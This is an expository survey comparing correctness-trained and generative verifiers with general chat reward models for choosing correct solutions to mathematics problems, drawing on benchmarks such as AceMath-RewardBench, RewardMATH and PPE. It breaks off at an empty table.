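# Correctness-trained and generative verifiers compared with general chat reward models for picking correct solutions

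## Picking one solution from many, and the models that do it

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each token partly at random, so it can solve a mathematics problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Many systems therefore sample several attempts, or candidate solutions, and return one of them. Often a second language model, called a verifier or a reward model, scores each candidate so that the system can choose.

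Reward models became widely used for training chatbots, where they predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers train other verifiers on solutions marked right or wrong, and some verifiers write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. On mathematics, both kinds of verifier often pick correct solutions more reliably than chat reward models do. It is harder to establish why, because the models differ in several ways at once.

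### Sampling and choosing

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the approach that later work in mathematics followed, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They wrote GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a verifier to score solutions. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection (here, N = 100). With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once.

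Selection cannot help if every candidate is wrong. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes verification as determining which of the generated solutions is returned. The highest accuracy selection can reach is oracle accuracy, also written pass@N, which is the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is correct.

Majority voting, which many papers call self-consistency, returns the final answer that occurs most often among the candidates. It needs no second model and takes the least compute of any selector. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hypothesis that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem from Google's PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

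Voting is much more accurate when most candidates are correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that when correct candidates were in the majority, the vote was right on 99.1% of Countdown puzzles (a number game) and 99.7% of GSM8K problems. When they were in the minority, it was right on 38.8% and 19.3%, respectively. To beat the vote, a verifier has to pick correct candidates when they are in the minority without overturning correct majorities.

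Sampled solutions often include a correct one that majority voting misses. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) drew 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems. At least one solution was correct for 85.2% of the problems, but majority voting was correct on only 68.4%. Drawing more samples does not always help majority voting. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about long videos, going from 8 to 16 candidates raised oracle accuracy from 78.8% to 82.5% but left majority voting at about 59%.

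Weighted voting combines the vote with the verifier. Each candidate's vote counts in proportion to its score, so an answer can win by being common, by scoring well, or by some mixture of the two. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) proposed an early version, arguing that a plain vote fails when most of the reasoning paths go wrong and a minority are sound. If candidate i has final answer aᵢ and score rᵢ, the rules are:

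- Majority voting returns the answer a with the largest number of candidates for which aᵢ = a.
- Best-of-N returns the answer of the single candidate with the largest rᵢ.
- Weighted voting returns the answer a with the largest sum of rᵢ over all candidates for which aᵢ = a.

### An example with eight candidates

Suppose a shop takes 25% off an $80 jacket, then a further 20% off the reduced price. The final price is $80 × 0.75 × 0.80 = $48. A model writes eight solutions to this problem, and a verifier scores each between 0 and 1.

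| Candidate | Answer | Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $44 | Adds the discounts and takes off 45% | 0.30 |
| 2 | $48 | Correct | 0.80 |
| 3 | $44 | Adds the discounts | 0.25 |
| 4 | $64 | Leaves out the first discount, in a neat and assured layout | 0.95 |
| 5 | $44 | Adds the discounts | 0.20 |
| 6 | $48 | Correct | 0.70 |
| 7 | $48 | Correct | 0.60 |
| 8 | $44 | Adds the discounts | 0.35 |

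Grouping the candidates by answer gives everything the three rules need.

| Answer | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.35 = 1.10 |
| $48 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 2.10 |
| $64 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting returns $44 and best-of-8 returns $64, both wrong. Weighted voting returns the correct answer, $48, because the common mistake has low scores and the high-scoring mistake occurs only once. If the scores of the four $44 solutions had averaged more than 0.525, their sum would have exceeded the 2.10 total for $48, and weighted voting would have failed too.

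The same ordering appears in practice. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, sampled 32 solutions per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition. A single solution was right 51.9% of the time. Best-of-32 with their verifier reached 60.8%, majority voting 66.6% and weighted voting 68.8%. Best-of-32 and weighted voting used the same verifier scores, so the eight-point difference between them came from the selection rule alone, and any comparison of two verifiers has to use the same rule for both.

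Best-of-N is also the rule most affected by a single bad score, and a larger pool makes one more likely. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to about 400 candidates and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to incorrect solutions that the verifier scored too highly.

### Measuring a selector

The plainest measure is the selection gap, the difference in final accuracy between two ways of choosing from the same candidates. It is hard to compare across benchmarks, since some leave much more room above the vote than others. A second measure divides by that room:

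share recovered = (selector accuracy − majority accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − majority accuracy)

A selector that matches the vote scores 0, one that always picks a correct candidate when one exists scores 1, and one that does worse than the vote scores below 0. The formula is undefined when the vote equals the oracle.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports this statistic for several selectors, each choosing from the same twelve candidates per problem. One selector has a panel of independently trained models solve the problem and picks the answer they most agree on. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the vote scored 65.4%, the panel 72.6% and the oracle 79.1%, so the panel recovered 7.2 of the 13.7 points between the vote and the oracle, or 53%. A single model scoring its own candidates reached 62.2%, which is below the vote and gives a share of −23%.

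The share should be read alongside the raw numbers. On GSM8K the same panel recovered 42%, close to the OlympiadBench result, but the gain was only half a point out of a possible 1.2. On the 2024 AIME it recovered 100%, or six problems on a test of thirty. Neither measure separates picking well from solving well because, as *Selecting or Solving?* points out, a strong verifier may beat the vote simply by working out the answer itself.

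### Three kinds of selector

The chat reward model is the oldest design in general use. Developers start from a pretrained language model, called the backbone, whose output layer normally gives a probability for every possible next token. They replace that layer with a small one that gives a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training data as pairs of responses to one prompt, in which a judge, either a person or another model, has chosen one and rejected the other. That choice is called a preference label. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a typical open family of such models, trained across general conversation tasks. The score reflects whatever the judges tended to favour, including correctness among other qualities.

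An outcome reward model can have exactly the same architecture but is trained on different labels. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known answer. For code, running tests can supply the labels. Such labels are objective and easy to produce, but they contain errors. A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning still counts as correct. *AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematical models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, notes that answer-checking software also sometimes rejects a correct answer because of its form. To address this, it ranked the solutions with an existing reward model and drew training examples from the highest-ranked correct ones and the lowest-ranked incorrect ones.

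Both of these are scalar reward models, which read a solution once and output a number. A generative verifier keeps the backbone's normal output layer and gives its verdict in text. In the simplest version in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the prompt ends with a question about whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". In a fuller version, the model writes a step-by-step check before giving the verdict. Because sampled checks vary, the score can be averaged over K of them; Zhang and colleagues usually used K = 32. They trained their verifiers for the task, while Toshniwal and colleagues prompted an existing reasoning model.

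One of their examples shows what a written check can add. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking them together. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at $8 rather than $16, and concludes that Tim saves $42 rather than $34. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the pair in its written check, and its averaged score was 0.0015. This is a single chosen case, so it is little evidence of how often a written check catches an error that a scalar model misses.

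### Two losses, and why neither identifies the label

A loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The standard one for chat reward models comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The loss on a pair is then

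L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because only their difference enters the formula.

Binary cross-entropy works on single solutions. Here the score p(x, y) = σ(z), where z is the model's raw output, and p estimates the probability that the solution is correct:

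L = −log p(x, y) for a correct solution, and L = −log(1 − p(x, y)) for an incorrect one.

In the jacket example, the correct candidate with a score of 0.80 would contribute a loss of 0.22, and the wrong one with 0.95 would contribute 3.00.

Best-of-N needs only the order of the scores within a problem, which either loss can provide. Weighted voting adds the scores, so their size matters too. Raw Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so they must first be converted to a positive scale. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a verifier that applies a sigmoid (σ) to its raw output before weighting the votes.

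The Bradley–Terry loss requires only that one member of each pair rank above the other, so it can be trained on correctness labels as well as on human preferences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula for human preferences by assuming that every response has a true value, that each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. *AceMath* instead ranks solutions by correctness. It takes six solutions to a problem, k of them correct, and averages the loss over all k(6 − k) pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. Two correct and four incorrect solutions, for example, make eight pairs. Montgomery and colleagues trained their verifier in much the same way, adding a term that keeps the scores centred near zero.

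The reverse substitution also works. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary binary classifiers on preference annotations and compared them with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, so both losses have been used with both kinds of label.

| Loss | Preference labels | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | *Skywork-Reward* | *AceMath*; Montgomery and colleagues |
| Binary cross-entropy or a similar classifier loss | Sun and colleagues | The scalar baseline of Zhang and colleagues |

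When the correctness labels are held fixed, the choice of loss function seems to matter little. Replacing Bradley–Terry loss with cross-entropy lowered the 72-billion-parameter *AceMath* reward model's average best-of-8 accuracy across seven benchmarks from 69.53% to 68.66%. Cobbe and colleagues, who used squared error by default, saw a negligible change when they switched to cross-entropy.

A model's output format does not show what kind of label it was trained on either. *RRC* (2026) reports training a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference dataset, from the same 3-billion-parameter backbone. Common terminology obscures this by using one name for both an architecture and a kind of label. *RMGAP* (2026), for instance, defines scalar reward models partly by their preference data.

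### What else changes when the selector changes

When one selector picks better than another in a test, the two may differ in at least six ways: labels, training problems, output format, backbone, model size, and verification compute, which is the computation spent scoring candidates rather than generating them.

Most published comparisons change several of these at once. *AceMath* compares its 72-billion-parameter reward model with, among others, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork chat reward model. Both output a single number, but the AceMath model learned from correctness labels, while the Skywork model learned from preferences. The AceMath model also has nine times as many parameters and was built from a model already trained extensively in mathematics. The training problems differ too, though less than the word "chat" suggests, since *AceMath* reports that 50% of Skywork's training data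 is mathematical. Comparing these two models therefore cannot show which of these factors caused a difference in their performance.

Comparisons of scalar and generative verifiers can also mix the effect of verifier type with the effect of model size. Montgomery and colleagues compared their scalar verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with Heimdall, a generative verifier built on a 32-billion-parameter model. Scoring each of 32 candidates once took the scalar verifier about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations and Heimdall about 3.1 × 10¹⁶, roughly 76 times as many. Part of the difference comes from writing out checks and part from the larger model.

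Some of these side factors are large enough to matter. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the *AceMath* reward model's average from 67.41% to 69.53%, more than twice the effect of changing the loss. Using a different mathematical backbone of the same size lowered the average by about half a point. A backbone can have a much bigger effect. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a chat reward model of 8 billion parameters built on Qwen3 averages 79.3 over seven reward-model benchmarks, while one of the same size built on Llama 3.1 averages 85.8. Those benchmarks cover more than mathematics, so the figures do not translate directly into best-of-N accuracy.

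Three explanations of the advantage over chat reward models follow from this list:

- **Training labels.** Chat reward models learn what judges prefer, and a verifier that learns from right-or-wrong marks is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, whatever its architecture.
- **Architecture.** A model that can write out a check catches errors that a model limited to one number after one reading will miss, even when both learn from the same labels.
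- **Verification compute.** The stronger verifiers spend more computation on each candidate, and much of their advantage would disappear if every method had the same budget.

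## How far general chat reward models fall short

AceMath-RewardBench, which NVIDIA researchers published in December 2024 alongside the models in *AceMath*, is the most direct test of the gap. Each of the four general chat reward models picked correct solutions less often on average than a majority vote did, while all four reward models specialised for mathematics picked them more often.

### Below the majority vote

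The test covers seven problem sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and undergraduate science. Eight language models each wrote eight solutions to every problem, for a pool of 64 per problem. Each run draws eight of these at random, and the reward model picks one by best-of-8. The accuracies below are averages over 100 runs. The last column is calculated with the share-recovered formula.

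| Selector | Type | Average accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Chat | 61.32% | −30% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 62.32% | −21% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Chat | 62.54% | −20% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Chat | 62.84% | −17% |
| Majority voting | No verifier | 64.95% | 0% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | Mathematics, scores each step | 66.24% | 11% |
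| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 67.41% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Mathematics | 68.46% | 29% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | Mathematics | 69.53% | 37% |
| Oracle | Upper limit | 77.21% | 100% |

The oracle scored 12.26 points above the vote, which was the largest possible gain. The best chat reward model scored 2.11 points below the vote, or −17% of the possible gain. AceMath-72B-RM scored 4.58 points above the vote, or 37% of the possible gain.

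Across seven problem sets, the four chat models scored below the vote in 27 of 28 cases. The exception was the larger Skywork model on College Math, which beat the vote by less than half a point. The next table shows the best chat model for each set.

| Problem set | Majority voting | Best chat model | AceMath-72B-RM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 96.22% | 95.94% | 97.23% | 98.86% |
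| MATH500 (high-school competitions) | 83.11% | 78.96% | 86.72% | 91.84% |
| Minerva Math (undergraduate) | 41.20% | 39.37% | 45.06% | 56.18% |
| GaoKao 2023 (college entrance) | 68.21% | 67.51% | 74.69% | 82.09% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.69% | 40.49% | 49.23% | 59.00% |
| College Math | 45.01% | 45.46% | 46.79% | 56.38% |
| MMLU STEM (science and engineering) | 78.21% | 78.20% | 87.01% | 96.15% |

The largest losses came on MATH500, where the two Skywork chat models scored 74.16% and 74.90%, more than eight points below the vote. Half of Skywork's training data is mathematical, so a lack of mathematics in training does not obviously explain the losses. Size does not explain the gap either, since AceMath-7B-RM has about a quarter as many parameters as the larger Skywork model but scored 4.57 points higher on average.

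The specialised models may lead partly because they were trained on solutions similar in style to the test solutions. The AceMath reward models were trained on solutions from 14 language models, including at least four of the eight that generated the test solutions. Another four of the eight belong to the Qwen family, as does Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B.

The selection rule also affects the comparison with the plain vote. Every reward model here used best-of-8, where a single bad score can lead to the wrong choice. Weighted voting with the same scores might have lifted the chat models above the plain vote. It would probably have helped the specialised models too, so the selection rule is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups.

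### Why the same models score 97% on one test and 22% on another

Chat reward models look far better on the mathematical part of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. Each item pairs a correct solution to a MATH500 problem with an incorrect one, and the reward model passes if it scores the correct one higher. Several chat reward models pass about 95% of the time or more, compared with 50% for random guessing.

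Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, argued that these results are misleading and built an alternative, RewardMATH. It also uses MATH500 problems, but each comes with one correct solution and nine incorrect ones. A model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so guessing would pass 10% of the time. The solutions come from 14 open and closed models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which uses RewardMATH to evaluate its own method.

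*AceMath* gives results on both tests:

| Model | Type | RewardBench (MATH500) | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50.00% | 10.00% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Chat | 98.70% | 20.50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 96.87% | 22.15% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Chat | 95.10% | 33.95% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Chat | 94.90% | 37.27% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | Mathematics, scores each step | 94.41% | 17.18% |
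| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | Mathematics, scores each step | 78.52% | 51.34% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 92.62% | 57.76% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Mathematics | 95.97% | 68.53% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | Mathematics | 97.09% | 68.94% |

The four chat reward models rank in exactly the opposite order on RewardBench and RewardMATH. ArmoRM, for example, ranks first among them on RewardBench and last on RewardMATH.

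Having to reject nine wrong solutions instead of one explains only part of the drop from RewardBench to RewardMATH. The Skywork model failed 3.13% of its RewardBench pairs. If each of the nine wrong solutions in RewardMATH were as easy to reject, the model would fail against at least one of them on at most 9 × 3.13%, or about 28%, of the problems. It would then have passed at least 72%, but it passed 22%. The remaining 50 points must come from differences between the solutions in the two tests.

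Those differences are partly stylistic. In RewardBench, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* points out that people often skip steps that a language model would write out. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which tests language models as judges on RewardMATH's 483 problems, notes that RewardBench's correct solutions have consistently fewer steps than its incorrect ones. A reward model that favoured short solutions could therefore do well on RewardBench without checking any mathematics. In RewardMATH, the correct solution is a GPT-4 rewrite, which looks much more like the incorrect ones.

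Skywork-o1-Open-PRM did worse than the chat models on RewardBench but better on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that the model may have done worse on RewardBench because it scores solutions step by step and the human-written solutions there skip steps.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found in *reWordBench* that minor changes to the input greatly reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust to paraphrasing and to other kinds of change.

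Math-Shepherd scored below every chat model in the table on RewardMATH, although it was built for mathematical reasoning. Strong general models prompted to act as judges did not do well either. GPT-4o passed 26.0% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.3%. According to the project page, most of the language models that graded solutions one at a time gave correct and incorrect ones the same score.

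RewardMATH also seems to predict a reward model's usefulness better than RewardBench does. Kim and colleagues trained language models to maximise the scores of different reward models, then tested the language models on mathematics. Their performance correlated strongly with the reward models' RewardMATH scores and hardly at all with their RewardBench scores. One small reward model, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, ranked near the top of RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench.

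### Pairs written by the same model

If the same model writes both solutions in a pair, a reward model can't use their authorship to tell which is correct. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, included a test of this kind in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They took prompts from five benchmarks whose answers a program can check, including MATH, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Python programming tasks (MBPP-Plus). Four language models each answered every prompt 32 times.

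The researchers then dropped most prompts on which a model was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. They drew five pairs from the 32 answers to each remaining prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows how often some reward models and judges preferred the correct answer.

| Reward model or judge | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 59% | 68% |
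| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 55% | 44% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 71% | 57% | 54% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 57% | 52% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70% | 57% | 58% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 53% | 59% |
| Verbosity baseline | 50% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5, ArenaHard prompt | 86% | 63% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5, Alpaca prompt | 63% | 56% | 52% |

The four chat models that got about 95–99% of RewardBench pairs right got only 70–73% of these MATH pairs right. A baseline that used only length scored 50%, no better than chance. On graduate science, none of the reward models reached 60%. On code, InternLM2-7B did worse than guessing. With many reward models, choosing from more programs eventually made the selected program less likely to be correct.

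PPE includes no reward model specialised for mathematics, so it cannot measure the gap directly. It shows that a prompted judge can beat every chat reward model tested on MATH, but the judge's score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Claude 3.5 scored 86% with one standard prompt and 63% with another.

*RM-Bench* (2024) uses the same safeguard. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions for its 447 MATH problems and 984 coding prompts, and known answers and unit tests determined which were correct.

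Being right on 70% of pairs is well above chance, but it may not be enough to beat a vote. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds across a whole group of candidates. A 70% success rate then means that each correct candidate is 7/3 times as likely to receive the top score as each incorrect one. If c of the eight candidates are correct, best-of-8 returns a correct one with probability

(7/3 × c) / (7/3 × c + 8 − c)

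With five correct candidates, the scorer has an 80% chance of picking a correct one, whereas a majority vote is certain to be right. With two correct candidates, the scorer's chance is 44%, and the vote fails whenever three of the six wrong candidates agree. A scorer of this quality therefore does most harm when the generator is usually right, because it overturns correct majorities. Raising its accuracy on pairs to 90% would raise the two figures to 94% and 75%. These figures are only illustrative, since real reward models judge some problems much more accurately than others.

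### A reward model that beat the vote by 11 points

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, report a result that seems to contradict these findings. They developed Weaver, which combines many imperfect verifiers, and assembled a pool of 33 reward models and prompted judges. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 solutions to each MATH500 problem. Majority voting was right on 83.0% of the problems, the best single reward model selected a correct solution on 94.4%, and the oracle reached 98.6%. That reward model therefore closed 73% of the gap between majority voting and the oracle. AceMath-72B-RM closed 41% on the same problems in AceMath-RewardBench, where the candidates were different and it chose among only eight at a time.

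The results table lists the winner only as the best reward model. The pool included chat models, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, and several models that score mathematical reasoning step by step. The result agrees with AceMath-RewardBench if one of the math models won, but it would be a serious counterexample if a chat model did.

The comparison also gives the reward model an advantage that a user would not have, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues identified the best individual verifiers by ranking them on agreement with the true labels. Luck in that choice could add only a point or two, since the standard error of a score near 94% on 500 problems is about one point. The main advantage is knowing which verifier suits the task, because accuracies within the pool differed by as much as 27.4 points on MATH500.

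The researchers also chose a reward model without using the test labels, by taking the one with the highest RewardBench score. Judging by the citation, this was INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a general reward model. It selected a correct solution on 78.2% of the MATH500 problems, below the vote and almost the same as taking the first solution generated (78.0%). Averaging the scores of the ten highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench did worse, at 75.4%.

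Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Weaver's solutions and scores in *FUSE*, using a different definition of "best" that gave the best verifier a smaller lead over the vote. They too used the true labels, but picked the verifier with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the rates at which it accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones. That verifier reached 87.2% on MATH500, against 82.4% for the vote, a lead of about five points rather than eleven.

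Averaging the scores of the whole pool, which needs no labels, reached 92.4%, compared with 75.4% for the ten RewardBench leaders. This gap suggests that the mathematical models and prompted judges supplied something that the general reward models lacked, although part of it may arise because a larger pool averages out more noise.

Other results from Weaver give reason not to dismiss general reward models altogether. The RewardBench leader that failed on MATH500 beat the vote by two to three points on graduate science, college-level subjects and a broad test of professional knowledge. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a weaker generator, Llama 3.1 8B, and reward models of at most 8 billion parameters. In that setting, the highest-ranked reward model on RewardBench scored 73.8% on MATH500, compared with 69.0% for the vote.

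That last result fits the Bradley–Terry calculation. The weaker generator was right on only about half of its attempts at MATH500, so the reward model had fewer correct majorities to overturn. But a weak generator does not guarantee that the reward model will beat the vote. The same small reward model lost to the vote in the other three subjects, and on graduate science it did worse than taking the first solution (25.4% against 28.3%).

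### Newer chat reward models

The four chat reward models in AceMath-RewardBench all date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on general tests. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks. At least some of that progress probably carries over to mathematics.

A higher benchmark score is still weak evidence that a reward model is better at selecting correct solutions. The RewardBench results show how much benchmark scores and selection ability can differ. Frick and colleagues also found that, among leading reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce chatbots that people liked less. An average over seven benchmarks is harder to inflate through one stylistic quirk, but it mixes mathematics with safety, conversation and other tasks.

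Recent selection experiments do not establish whether the gap between chat and specialised reward models has narrowed, partly because researchers have begun to use other kinds of verifier. For a new test on problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Lee and colleagues used nine open language models as judges and no scalar chat reward models. To show that the gap has narrowed, a study would have to compare a recent chat reward model with a specialised one on the same mathematical candidates, using the same selection rule. On AceMath-RewardBench, which tested 2024 models under those conditions, the best chat reward model trailed the two AceMath models by 4.6 and 6.7 points.

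## The case that training labels matter most

On AceMath-RewardBench, AceMath-7B-RM picked a correct solution 67.41% of the time and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B 62.32%. The two models are about the same size, both use a Bradley–Terry training loss, and each reads a solution once and outputs a single number. Architecture and verification compute therefore can't explain the 5.1-point gap. The most obvious remaining difference is that the Skywork model learned from preference labels and the AceMath model from correctness labels.

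The strongest version of the label explanation is that chat reward models are poor verifiers only because they are trained on preferences, which are a poor guide to correctness. If so, developers could turn the same architecture into a good verifier by training it on different labels.

### Random and systematic errors

A judge who sometimes prefers a wrong solution does not necessarily spoil a reward model. Suppose the judge prefers the correct solution in a fraction q of comparisons of some kind. With enough data, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when

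r(correct) − r(wrong) = log(q / (1 − q))

which is positive whenever q is above one half. If the judge slips at random on 20% of pairs, the difference is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and the model still ranks the correct solution first.

Systematic errors do not average out in this way. Suppose the same judge prefers the wrong solution 60% of the time when it is neatly laid out and sounds confident. For those pairs q is 0.4 and the difference is −0.41, so a perfectly trained model ranks the wrong solution first. More comparisons from this judge would only make the estimate of −0.41 more precise. Marking both solutions against a known answer makes q equal to 1, however they are presented.

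Results on code fit this account. InternLM2-7B-Reward did worse than guessing on Frick and colleagues' code pairs, which purely random errors would not cause, apart from sampling noise. Judging by length alone matched guessing on their MATH pairs but did much worse on code, so a length bias that is harmless in mathematics could do a lot of harm in code.

Labels from running tests would avoid a judge's biases, but they can still be wrong, because a program can pass every test and fail on an input the tests leave out. Frick and colleagues did not include a reward model trained on test results, so their figures show a problem with preference labels but not how much improving the labels would help.

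Correctness labels in mathematics can also be systematically wrong. If a checking program always rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, the reward model learns to give decimal answers lower scores. The label explanation requires only that such errors harm the reward model less than a judge's biases do.

### From GSM8K to Qwen2.5-Math-RM

Cobbe and colleagues trained their GSM8K verifier on final-answer correctness, without preference data. To score solutions, they used a language model's output for one special token, shifted and scaled by only two added parameters. They also kept training the model to predict text, which made it a better verifier.

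By default, this verifier gave a score after every token. A version that scored only the finished solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted, fitting its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, brought it up to about the level of the token-by-token version. Two rather different designs therefore ended up performing similarly when the labels were the same.

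The labels helped only when there were many of them. With few training problems, selecting solutions with a verifier was no better than using a model trained only to write solutions. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a verifier with little data memorises the correct answers before it learns the general features of correct reasoning.

Alibaba's Qwen team used far more problems to train its reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, with six solutions to each. The team marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer and discarded problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, since these have no right solution to compare with a wrong one. To keep the remaining problems from being too easy, the team drew solutions from models of several sizes and stages of training.

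Everything else came from chat reward modelling. The team kept the usual single-number output, which they computed with two small layers, and took the loss from OpenAI's 2022 work on training models with human feedback. The report describes the right-or-wrong marks as establishing "preference signals" among the solutions.

The resulting model usually beat the vote. The table gives its average accuracy on the seven English problem sets that AceMath-RewardBench later used. The candidate solutions came from three generators that reason in text without running code.

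| Generator | Single solution | Majority of 8 | Best-of-8 | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 56.9% | 60.6% | 64.5% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 62.9% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.8% | 0.6 |

The gain shrinks as the generator improves, because the majority answer is correct more often and the reward model has more chances to overturn a correct answer. Training on correctness labels did not remove this main weakness of best-of-N. With the 72-billion-parameter generator, the reward model scored below majority voting on two of the seven test sets. On the science and engineering questions of MMLU STEM, it scored 80.1%, compared with 84.9% for majority voting and 80.8% for a single solution.

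### How AceMath made its labels

*AceMath* follows the Qwen recipe closely but draws its solutions from a much wider range of models. The researchers built the main part of the training set as follows:

1. They took about 350,000 mathematics problems and used answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the reference answers.
2. They sampled four solutions to each problem from each of 14 language models, or 56 per problem.
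3. They marked each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference, using the Qwen team's checking software.
4. They scored the solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, then drew at random from the 14 highest-scoring right ones and the 14 lowest-scoring wrong ones.
5. They kept six solutions per problem, with a balance of right and wrong, and dropped problems where all the solutions had the same mark.

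They then added examples to make the model less sensitive to style. Models tend to answer multiple-choice questions briefly when the prompt contains brief examples, so the researchers generated short solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems. For another 30,000 problems, they used solutions from AceMath's own generators. The final set has 356,000 problems.

These labels can be wrong because the reference answers came from GPT-4o-mini, which *AceMath* describes as weaker in mathematics than Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Where GPT-4o-mini made a mistake, the software would have marked correct solutions wrong.

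Sorting by score gives some protection against labelling errors, because a correct solution marked wrong would probably score well with the Qwen reward model and so would seldom be among the 14 lowest. But convincing wrong solutions also score well and tend to be left out, and a verifier most needs to learn to reject those. Sorting also means that the Qwen model's scores influence AceMath's training data. This does little to weaken the case that labels matter most, since the Qwen model had itself learned from final answers.

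NVIDIA's documentation page *AceMath 7B RM* describes the model trained on this data as a standard sequence classifier, with a linear layer that computes the score from the final token. Training handles all the right–wrong pairs for a problem at once. Training on the pairs separately gave almost the same accuracy but took 3.7 times as long.

| | GSM8K verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-RM | AceMath-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
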